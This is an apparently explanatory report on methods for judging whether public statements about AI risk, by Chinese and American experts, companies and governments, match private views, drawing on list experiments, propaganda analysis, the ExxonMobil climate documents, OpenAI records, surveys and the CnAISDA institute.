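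Suppose ten scientists all privately fear losing control of AI. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak only after two colleagues have, the fourth after three, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first scientist speaks and nobody follows, because no one is willing to be second. If the second scientist becomes slightly bolder and needs only one colleague to go first, there are two speakers. The third then speaks, followed by the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken. A study of public statements would report that concern had risen from 10 to 100 per cent, although nobody had become more worried.

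Diplomacy can make governments sound more or less worried than they are. A government that wants a say in international rules has a reason to sound concerned at a summit. But admitting fear weakens a government's bargaining position, because the other side can then demand more in return for an agreement. Officials may also play down a danger when they suspect a rival is using it to hold them back, as the Chinese foreign ministry may have done when it complained of "fearmongering" in September 2026.

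Companies also have incentives to exaggerate distant risks and minimise present ones. Talk of world-changing danger makes a product sound powerful, attracts staff who care about safety and can support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Admitting that a current product is dangerous invites lawsuits and regulation and may put customers off. Some academics have commercial interests too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who often warns about unsafe AI, is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

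### List experiments in China

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements and reports how many it agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. The estimate is

share holding the sensitive opinion = average count with the extra statement − average count without it.

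If the averages are 2.2 and 1.5, about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Comparing this share with the share who agree when asked directly shows how many people may be misreporting their opinion.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) asked Chinese internet users four common questions about support for the regime, both directly and in lists. The share expressing support was about 25 percentage points higher when they were asked directly. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) asked 1,602 people in a 2018 online survey how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users and the police. Some respondents' lists included "the central government" as a fifth item, and others' included their local government.

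Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two online surveys, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents and quotas for age, gender, income and province. Hickel's *Support for government in China* includes their results in a summary of this research. The table gives their June figures for direct questions and approximate list results, alongside those of Nicholson and Huang.

| Study | Opinion | Asked directly | Estimated from lists |
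|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| | Government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| | China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% |
| | Supports removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37% |

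Support appeared lower on every question when it was measured with the lists. For example, the gap was about 5 points for trust in local government and about 23 for the term-limit decision, which was closely tied to Xi. Carter, Carter and Schick give the average gap as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another, so its exact size is uncertain.

An earlier study by Wenfang Tang, based on face-to-face interviews from 2012–13, found a gap of only 4 points. People may have become more cautious since then, but the interview method could also explain the smaller gap, because an interviewer who watches someone count statements on their fingers may be able to guess which ones they chose.

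The gaps may have causes besides fear. Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored high on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that people praise the government partly out of politeness. High earners overstated their trust in both levels of government, while low earners did not. Professors and company leaders are closer to the high earners, so they may hide more of their views than the average citizen.

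*In Search of Self-Censorship* measures self-censorship by counting how often people decline to answer questions about their government. In many authoritarian countries, people decline no more often than in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that most citizens of authoritarian countries secretly despise their rulers. Self-censorship was higher under regimes without electoral competition for the top office, including China's.

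List experiments have their own errors. Respondents who fear online surveillance may give a safe answer even in a list, so true support for the government could be lower than the estimates. Careless answers can make the estimates too low. Respondents who pick numbers at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, which looks like 50 per cent agreement with the sensitive statement. If a fifth of respondents answered this way, true support of 90 per cent would appear as 82 per cent, even if nobody concealed their views. Carter, Carter and Schick excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and their results changed little when they also removed inattentive ones.

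These results are even harder to apply to AI, because the surveys asked about support for the government, where everybody knows the approved answer. On extreme AI risk, the approved answer was unclear for years and probably changed in 2026. It would therefore make no sense to subtract 25 points from the share of Chinese experts who express concern, since some experts may be hiding worry and others indifference.

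A list experiment on AI experts would also need far more participants than most researchers could recruit. If individual counts typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, 1,000 people in each group give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 25 points, so an estimate of 50 per cent would have a range of about 25 to 75 per cent.

### Do Chinese experts mean what they say?

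Two online essays take nearly opposite views of this question, although the later one doesn't mention the earlier. The pseudonymous Lao Mein (2023) posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Some readers had taken new Chinese AI guidelines as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to restrain AI. Lao Mein dismissed the guidelines as public relations. Lao Mein argued that Chinese scientists are used to Western colleagues and "know to say the right words" to get their papers published, so a warning in a Peking University paper was no evidence that educated people in China took the danger seriously.

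Lao Mein's main evidence was the weakness of China's AI safety movement. Most people on its forums were foreigners or lived abroad, and they wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. Only one group there was doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for it personally.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines Zhang Bo and two heads of state-backed laboratories, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. It treats their mostly Chinese audiences as a sign of sincerity, but acknowledges that prominent people sometimes repeat a message because they are told to, and that some may talk about safety to join what they see as a global class of far-sighted technologists.

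Huang's warnings don't fit the claim that these experts were mainly trying to please Westerners. If they were, their warnings should be mostly in English and mostly from after 2023, when Western interest surged. But Huang wrote in Chinese in 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain, and wondered whether they would prove to be angels or devils. In 2021 he, Gao and others published their paper on the dangers of AGI in a Chinese engineering journal, where they had no Western reviewers to satisfy. That paper matches Lao Mein's description of a warning from Peking University, so the post may be describing a paper that its own explanation doesn't fit.

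People who only wanted to say the right words would probably choose familiar ones. In 2022 Zhang dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, and worried instead about fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio). Huang has hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity. These statements would be unlikely to win over Western safety researchers. Zhou's proposal that safety and capability should advance at the same rate is less distinctive, because he presented it soon after METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, published a similar graph. He may have borrowed the idea and still believe it.

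Conduct provides another check on public statements. Shanghai AI Lab, which Zhou runs, does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities, so he has backed his statements with resources. Huang has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, but his academy has produced little safety research. He also signed a 2023 open letter, organised by an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2025 he told an interviewer that the right response was to strengthen defences instead of slowing progress. He may have sounded more alarmed when addressing foreigners, as Lao Mein would expect, or he may have changed his mind.

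Although domestic motives remain possible, the evidence counts strongly against the idea that Chinese warnings are mainly a performance for Westerners.

The essay doesn't show how many Chinese experts are worried, because it covers three scientists chosen from among the most vocal. Lao Mein's broader claim was that the intelligentsia as a whole paid little attention, and the sincerity of three scientists can't refute that. In comments below the post, Lao Mein described colleagues who did not deny the danger. They found it interesting, said they might take a well-paid job working on it, and went back to their tasks. This sounds like low salience, which is compatible with sincere concern among a few leading scientists.

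Other readers disputed even the general picture. One complained that the post offered almost no evidence. Another said an interview they had given to a Chinese magazine about AI safety had received more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Lao Mein also expected China to have no real AI safety field five years later if nothing changed. Concordia recorded a rise in Chinese safety papers over the following year, which counts against that forecast.

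A researcher could test the performance theory more directly by pairing statements that the same expert made in Chinese and English within a few months of each other. Coders would read both statements in the same language, without knowing where the expert had spoken. If the remarks to foreigners regularly expressed more concern, that would support the theory.

### Wartime propaganda and captured records

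During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German broadcasts and newspapers to work out what Nazi leaders knew, expected and planned. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), the political scientist Alexander George later compared the analysts' inferences with captured German records and found that most of those he could check were correct.

The best-known example concerns the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that Germany fired at Britain from June 1944. In 1943 German propagandists began to promise revenge with a new weapon, and British analysts had to decide whether it existed or the promise was a bluff. They reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not raise German hopes if he expected to disappoint them within a few months, because morale would suffer. They concluded that he probably believed the weapon was real and would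 soon be ready. They were right about the weapon, although Germany first used it later than its leaders had hoped.

The analysts asked why Goebbels would want Germans to hear a statement at that moment, and what he would have to believe for that to make sense. They could do this without believing the statement itself. George found that the appearance or disappearance of a single theme could be more informative than how often propagandists repeated it, so a researcher who only counted words would have missed some of the best clues.

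The method depended on conditions that are only partly present for AI. Goebbels's ministry gave detailed instructions to the German press, so a change in wording often reflected a decision at the top. Analysts read the output every day and knew what was normal. Chinese official texts come closer to these conditions than American ones. Arcesati observed that Xi had apparently not mentioned loss of control in AI before, which is the kind of clue George valued. But the wartime analysts were usually trying to infer plans for the coming weeks or months. Chinese leaders may not yet have decided what they think about superintelligence, in which case there is no hidden view for analysts to find.

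George's success rate also applies only to the inferences he could check. Captured archives were incomplete, and leaders leave more records of military operations than of their private doubts.

### Public and private messages in the Berlin crisis

Scholars of international relations have often argued that public threats are more credible than private ones, because a leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak at home, while one who abandons a private threat may face no consequences. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this with more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city.

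Min explains that earlier scholars relied on formal models and historical case studies, which let them pick examples that suited their arguments. He and Katagiri instead used text analysis and machine learning to build a data set of private statements, public statements and public actions. They compared these with the White House's assessments of how determined the Soviet Union was.

Actions influenced the White House more than private messages did, and private messages influenced it more than public statements. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* attributes the greater influence of private messages partly to noise in public communication. Officials had to pick out the few public statements that mattered from a constant stream of speeches and press statements, while private messages communicated more precisely.

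The study measures what persuaded American officials, not whether their assessments were accurate. A private message could have strongly influenced the White House's assessment and still been a bluff. The messages were also a form of negotiation between adversaries, so a memo that Soviet leaders wrote for each other would be better evidence of what they believed.

For a government trying to understand another's view of AI, the results support paying more attention to confidential talks and to actions such as delaying a model. They don't show how wrong outsiders would be if they had only the speeches, because measuring that would require comparing each side's public statements with its internal discussions.

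### ExxonMobil's public and internal documents

Climate change offers the closest precedent for comparing what a company says about a global danger in private and in public. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, coded 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed in 1999. They recorded whether each document stated that climate change was real and human-caused, whether it described the effects as serious and whether it expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. The most public documents were advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) in *The New York Times*.

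| Documents | Total | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Of those, accepted that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 newspaper advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. The risk that climate policy would leave the company with oil and gas it could not sell came up in 24 other documents but in no advertorial.

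One of the two researchers coded all the documents, and the other independently coded a random 36 of them. Their alpha for each document's overall position on the first question was 0.85, which is above Krippendorff's threshold for firm conclusions. However, both coders were also the authors, and a bias they shared would not lower alpha. *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*, in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, quotes a 2015 tweet in which Oreskes had already answered "Of course they did!" to the question of whether Exxon deliberately misled the public. Using coders who had no stake in the result and didn't know which documents were public would have removed this objection.

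#### A rule about reasonable doubt

The 80 per cent figure depends on how Supran and Oreskes treated early doubts. Scientists were less certain about climate change in 1980 than in 2000, so they did not count every early doubt against the company. They exempted doubts that warming was happening if the document was published by the end of 1990, and doubts that humans were causing it if the document was published by the end of 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, concluded in 1990 that warming was happening and in 1995 that humans were causing it.

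Without the exemptions, only 3 of 18 internal documents accept human-caused warming outright, 11 mix acceptance with doubt, and 4 express only doubt. The internal documents therefore look much less certain than they do in the headline figure. But the difference between public and private statements remains, since 14 of the 18 internal documents (78 per cent) accept the science at least partly, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials (19 per cent).

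A second difficulty is that the internal documents run from 1977 to 1995 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, so part of any difference could reflect a change of view over time. But scientific knowledge became firmer during those years, so the later advertorials should have expressed less doubt. Supran and Oreskes also found the same pattern when they used only the years when the groups of documents overlapped. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, company scientists were publishing papers that contradicted advertorials from the same years.

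#### The company's objections

ExxonMobil responded in the same journal in October 2020, as Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. In *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study covered less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials and blurred the separate histories of Exxon and Mobil. He also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis specialist, who wrote that the coding scheme "shows bias".

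Supran and Oreskes (2020) gave a good answer to the first objection in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. They replied that at most 4 per cent of the company's advertorials took a position on climate change, so a study of climate change would naturally use only a small fraction of them. After learning of further relevant advertorials, they coded a total of 1,448 advertisements and reported in an addendum that the results strengthened their conclusion.

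The second objection had more force against the original study, which quotes an internal Exxon document from 1979 that predicted "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050" and a 1997 advertorial that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Mobil placed that advertorial two years before it merged with Exxon, so Exxon's knowledge can't establish that Mobil was misleading anyone. Supran and Oreskes partly address this in their reply by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which acknowledged scientific uncertainty but warned that melting ice could flood many coastal cities. They also point out that the original study had named the company behind each advertorial.

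Supran and Oreskes dismissed Neuendorf's review partly because ExxonMobil had paid for it, which Swarup's comment did not disclose. The payment is a good reason to check her arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Supran and Oreskes also note that Swarup did not challenge their findings about the 187 documents themselves. Their later study, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), relied less on hand coding and used algorithms to compare the wording of 180 documents. It found that the company had overemphasised some terms and topics in public and avoided others. This makes it less likely that the original result came only from the coding rules, although the same two researchers conducted both studies.

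A similar comparison for AI should match public and private texts from the same company, on the same question and from about the same time. Comparing an email expressing worry from one company with an optimistic advertisement from another would repeat the weakest part of the ExxonMobil study.

### Private records from AI companies

No comparable collection exists for AI companies, but outsiders have seen some of their documents. *Time* obtained one through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. It was a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. Some lawmakers wanted the AI Act to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict legal duties. OpenAI argued against this, writing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". GPT-3 was its main language model at the time.

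In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that governments should regulate AI and proposed licences for the most powerful models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had argued in a private paper that GPT-3 did not belong in the EU's strictest permitted category. Someone who heard only the testimony would not have learned that OpenAI had opposed a specific and fairly demanding rule for its own products. Critics went further and saw a contradiction between asking for regulation in public and opposing it in private. The documents do not establish this, because a person can consistently believe that future models need a licence and that GPT-3 did not belong in that category. ChatGPT had also appeared between the paper and the testimony.

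Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, and the lawsuit made a larger set of records public. In one email, sent to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman doubted that anybody could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. Three months earlier, he had written on his public blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The email is consistent with the blog post, and it adds a motive for building the technology anyway.

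Public and private statements were further apart on openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. Musk replied, "Yup." The announcement did not promise that OpenAI would always publish everything, but most readers would have expected more openness than Sutskever was planning. OpenAI's leaders could therefore be fairly frank about extreme risk but less frank about how they would run the company.

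These examples show that such gaps exist in AI companies. A handful of documents can't show how common they are.

### Two accounts of the September 2026 talks

Outsiders have only each government's public account of the US-China talks on AI in September 2026, and no internal record. On 25 September the American side announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

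Both sides say that the two governments will hold a dialogue about AI. This is the best-supported fact, because each side could have contradicted the other and neither did. But only the American side said that both leaders had agreed on the dialogue's name. Xi may have accepted "super intelligence" in person, and his officials may then have preferred a more neutral term in writing. Or the Americans may have mistaken politeness for agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's remark that it respected the American wording fits both explanations, because it neither adopts the term nor denies that Xi accepted it.

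A researcher should record the dialogue as a joint commitment and the agreement on terminology as an American claim. Neither account is good evidence of whether Xi expects or fears superintelligence, but the wording suggests what each government wanted others to hear. Washington presented its own term as common ground, while Beijing avoided adopting the term or arguing about it.

Notes taken by interpreters and officials could settle what the leaders said. American classified records are normally due for automatic declassification after 25 years, in this case around 2051, but officials can withhold them for longer. China may never release its records.

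### The limits of private records

The private documents that become public are also selected. Journalists, campaigners and lawyers look for documents that contradict a company's public statements, because documents that match them are not news. Suppose a company has 1,000 internal documents about a risk, and 50 of them contradict its public statements. If each contradictory document has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance, about ten contradictory documents and nine or ten others will become public. Roughly half the released documents will contradict the company's public statements, although only 5 per cent of all its documents do.

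The ExxonMobil study has this problem with its internal documents. Inside Climate News had already published 28 of the 32, and the company complained that its accusers had picked statements selectively. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes the documents that became public and may not describe everything the company wrote. But the argument that the company misled people depends less on that percentage than on whether its managers had read the science, which a few genuine memos addressed to them are enough to establish.

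Both sides in a lawsuit choose which parts of the private record to show. OpenAI published several of its founders' early emails in March 2024, a few days after Musk sued, because they supported its defence. In January 2026, after Musk's lawyers quoted from the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company released longer passages and argued that the quotations had left out important context. Researchers should look for the full document and record who released it and why.

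People also write private messages to achieve something. In 2015, Altman emailed Musk, a rich potential backer who was known to fear AI and distrust Google. Altman may have meant every word, but he was also writing what Musk was likely to want to hear. OpenAI's paper for EU officials was lobbying. Inside a company, a safety team may exaggerate a danger to get a larger budget, and a product team may play it down to meet a deadline. Employees who have seen colleagues' emails in court may stop putting their doubts in writing.

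Some private remarks are less considered than public ones. A chief executive may spend a week on a speech and ten seconds on a text message. The message could be more honest, but it could also be a joke or reflect a passing mood. If the two conflict, a researcher needs further evidence before deciding which represents the executive's view.

The most serious problem in comparing countries is that private records become public much more often in some than in others. American courts, leaks and congressional investigations have exposed a fair amount of what AI companies say internally. Outsiders have seen very little from Chinese companies and almost nothing from Chinese leaders' discussions of AI. A search for contradictions between public and private statements would therefore find mostly American ones, even if Chinese speakers were no more candid. Submissions to the EU are a partial exception,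 because its access rules cover documents its institutions hold, whatever the sender's nationality. A researcher could request what American and Chinese companies wrote to EU institutions about the AI Act and compare each company's submissions with its public statements from the same months.

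## Checking a reading against surveys, interviews and conduct

Private records of what governments think about AI are rare, so researchers usually test their reading of public statements against other evidence that outsiders can observe. This is triangulation, which means checking one kind of evidence against others that have different weaknesses. Researchers should write down beforehand what the other evidence ought to show if their reading is right, because it is easy to explain afterwards why almost any event fits.

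A researcher might take Xi's July 2026 call for measures against loss of control over AI as a sign that China's leaders fear losing control of it. That reading leads to different predictions than the rival reading that they mainly want a say in international rules.

| What to look for | If leaders fear loss of control | If they mainly want a say in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| China attends summits and signs declarations | Likely | Likely |
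| A new body represents China in talks on AI safety | Likely | Likely |
| The government funds and staffs its own testing | Likely | Unlikely |
| The law requires companies to test for loss of control | Likely in time | Unlikely |
| A leading company delays a model for safety reasons, under official pressure | Possible | Very unlikely |

The first two rows fit both readings, so they don't help the researcher choose between them. For the fourth row, suppose, with invented figures, that the researcher thinks the readings equally likely and puts the chance of a legal duty to test within three years at 60 per cent if leaders fear loss of control and 10 per cent under the other reading. If the duty appears, the odds that leaders fear loss of control become 0.6/0.1, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent. If three years pass without it, the odds become 0.4/0.9, a probability of about 31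 per cent. Another observation would multiply the odds again only if it were independent of the first, so hiring inspectors to enforce the new duty would add almost nothing.

Sheehan named some indicators in advance. In August 2024 he wrote that strengthening institutions that work on frontier AI safety would be a sign of the Chinese government's concern, and that creating a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, whose core mission was to test models, would be a stronger one. Six months later China had a self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but it did not test models, so China had met the stronger indicator more in name than in substance. Sheehan had partly allowed for this by adding that the new body's mission, leadership and powers would show what the government wanted from it.

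### Surveys of students, the public and researchers

Surveys can reach people who have never said anything about AI in public. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024) reports the views of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, collected from 18 to 20 April 2024. Its table compares their views with those of American adults in polls from 2022 and 2023.

| Subject | Chinese students | American adults |
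|---|---|---|
| AI brings more good than harm | 80% agree | 35% agree |
| Pausing large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| Effects of AI on daily life | 49% largely unworried | 72% largely unworried |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 55–82% for |
| AI as a threat to humanity | 17% agree | 44% think extinction at least somewhat likely |

The survey paper concludes that the students worry less about an existential threat from AI than people in the United States and Europe do. This may be true, but the comparison is loose because it compares students at two elite universities with adults of all ages, who were asked different questions about the threat to humanity. The Americans were less worried than the students about AI's effect on daily life. In another poll, American adults ranked AI last among several possible causes of human extinction,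 as the students did.

The students' answers also depended on what they were comparing. They put AI below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a cause of extinction. But when they chose the most worrying risk from AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes. A writer could make the students sound indifferent or alarmed by choosing which result to quote. The published summary can also mislead, since it gives the share of students who want the government to regulate AI as 31 per cent, while the article gives 85.3 per cent.

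The team recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid them a small sum. Because the invitation was open, there is no list of people invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate. With 1,028 responses, the margin of error is about three percentage points, but that covers only chance and not the possibility that students who like AI were more willing to take part.

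Some students may have given guarded answers, because they had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which weakened the promise of anonymity. The Jamestown Foundation rightly singles out the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the popular answers matched government policy. But most Americans also favour regulation, so fear needn't explain the Chinese result. Asked about AI risks, 27 per cent of the students put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. That is an awkward answer to give in China, which suggests that many of them answered fairly freely. List experiments, which hide individual answers, would give a better estimate of how many held back.

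The wording of a survey question can affect the answers more than the respondents' country does. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing group led by Yi Zeng, asked Chinese respondents about a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 27 per cent supported it. When it asked whether every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, 91 per cent said yes.

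International pollsters ask the same question in every country they survey, but their samples differ. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, against 35 per cent of Americans. The gap was almost the same in Ipsos's 2024 survey, at 83 against 39 per cent. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, which may explain part of the optimism. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but it did not include China.

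General optimism about AI is also a poor guide to particular fears. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that fear of AI replacing workers has risen steeply in China over the past two years, among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. A poll that measured only "concern about AI" would show an increase, although this fear has nothing to do with loss of control. Fear of unemployment might even draw officials' attention away from extreme risks.

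Surveys of researchers come closer to the experts whom most comparisons quote. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues (2018) asked people who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would outperform humans at every task. The typical forecast was about 30 years among Asian respondents and 74 among North Americans. The study assigned people to regions by where they had been undergraduates, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California counted as Asian. Only 21 per cent of those invited replied. An early forecast also doesn't imply worry, since some people look forward to such machines. The same team's much larger 2023 survey drew 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The headline results combine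 all countries, so they can't show whether Chinese researchers worry more or less than American ones.

### Interviews and closed dialogues

Interviewers can ask about the reasons for a decision, which documents often leave out. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied CnAISDA through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They describe months of rumours in late 2024, when several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's institute. The result was a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one of them. A reader of the launch document alone might have thought the network reflected a considered view of how best to organise safety work.

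They also found that CnAISDA's website was only in English and that its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. It seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. "Safety" came before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese. These details support their conclusion that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad.

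The interviews left much uncertain. Singer and colleagues found the leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They suggested that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, might be the sponsor. AI Frontiers later reported that an official from the commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing, which supports their suggestion. Singer and colleagues also could not tell what duties CnAISDA would take on, or why it included an industrial development centre with little connection to AI. The centre might have been there to provide administrative support or to speak for developers. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, but they present this as an inference about motive. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) also describes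 CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in such discussions.

Anonymity makes such interviews possible but also makes their results hard to check. Singer and colleagues do not name a source for the rumours or the rival bids, so a reader can't tell whether one person or five described the competition, or whether a source belonged to a losing side. Without exposing anyone, researchers could state how many interviewees supported a claim and what kind of institution they worked for.

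Singer and colleagues also wrote in June 2025 that the World AI Conference in July would test CnAISDA's influence, depending on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Concordia AI reported that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference. CnAISDA convened a plenary session at which companies updated a set of safety commitments, adding a promise to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that five companies signed for the first time, but AI Frontiers noticed that DeepSeek, which had signed the earlier version, was missing from the signatories. This was a partial success at best, and the test would have been more useful if Singer and colleagues had specified beforehand what would count as failure.

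Officials and experts can also learn about each other in government dialogues and in unofficial meetings known as Track II. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) accepts that Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, but argues that conversation often makes clear whether the other side has given the problem serious thought. It's hard to improvise answers about which tests a laboratory runs, what result would stop a release and who would give the order. As Sheehan says, such conversations can show understanding and effort, but they don't guarantee action.

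Participants' accounts need checking as well. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an American involved under President Biden recalls that China gave the first proposals to discuss AI "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. In this account, Beijing changed its mind when it saw that the world expected leadership from both powers and that it would give up little by talking. That supports the diplomatic reading of China's motives, but it is one side's memory of the other's thinking. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* draws a similar conclusion from who ran the earlier talks. China's technology ministries played supporting roles, and Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue as part of stabilising relations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, which suggests that Washington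 cared more about managing the technology's risks.

The same few people attend many of these meetings. Andrew Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Xue Lan has signed two of its statements. They co-wrote a 2024 article on extreme risks with Western scientists, and both helped build CnAISDA. A diplomat who hears the same concern at three dialogues may therefore be hearing it from the same person, such as Xue, each time.

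Attendance lists can show how small the pool of invited experts is. Suppose 30 Chinese experts attend one dialogue, 25 attend another, and 20 attend both. If the organisers had invited people at random from a single pool, it would contain about 30 × 25 / 20, or 38 people. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The real pool is probably larger, because organisers like to invite people they already know, but that habit is also why attendees' views should be generalised with caution. Visitors meet a selected group too. The researchers in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* hoped to match well-known safety research centres abroad, including one in London. Their ambition is good evidence of a committed community, but engineers who never think about safety would have had little reason to be there.

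### Rules, money, tests and promises

Few of China's binding AI rules address extreme risks directly. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, companies must register models and obtain approval before release, but no law requires them to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Chinese regulators can be strict in other areas. A recent regulation bans virtual partners and family members for minors, although Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the final version dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to implement at scale.

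The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes two state laws that explicitly address catastrophe. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has passed a similar law. On this test, American law addresses extreme risks more directly, though only in certain states, while Chinese regulators have more power to stop a release.

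Spending and staffing are better evidence of a government's commitment than a declaration, because the money could have gone elsewhere. By this measure, the American government's commitment weakened in 2025. Singer and colleagues report that the founding director of its AI safety institute resigned soon after Trump took office. The United States had promised $11 million to an international network of institutes, but $3.8 million was to come through an aid agency that the administration had largely dismantled. The institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and kept many of its functions. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), 22 days after the model's release. The assessment compared the model's general and cyber abilities with those of American systems, which is useful for safety but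 also for tracking a competitor.

In China, much of the visible growth has been in research. The Cognitive Revolution cites a Concordia database in which Chinese AI safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Research on large models in general also grew quickly, so the share devoted to safety would be a better measure than the number of papers. Companies may be starting to follow, since Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department.

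#### Published safety tests

Concordia also found that five of ten leading Chinese AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's summary of a *New York Times* story. SemiAnalysis found published results for only 3.6 per cent of Chinese model releases. The two findings are compatible because Concordia counted firms and SemiAnalysis counted releases. A company that releases 80 models and publishes test results for one counts as a reporting firm in Concordia's figure, but only one of its 80 releases counts as reported in SemiAnalysis's. Concordia's figure is better for judging whether firms have begun to report tests, and SemiAnalysis's is better for judging whether a user can expect results for a given model.

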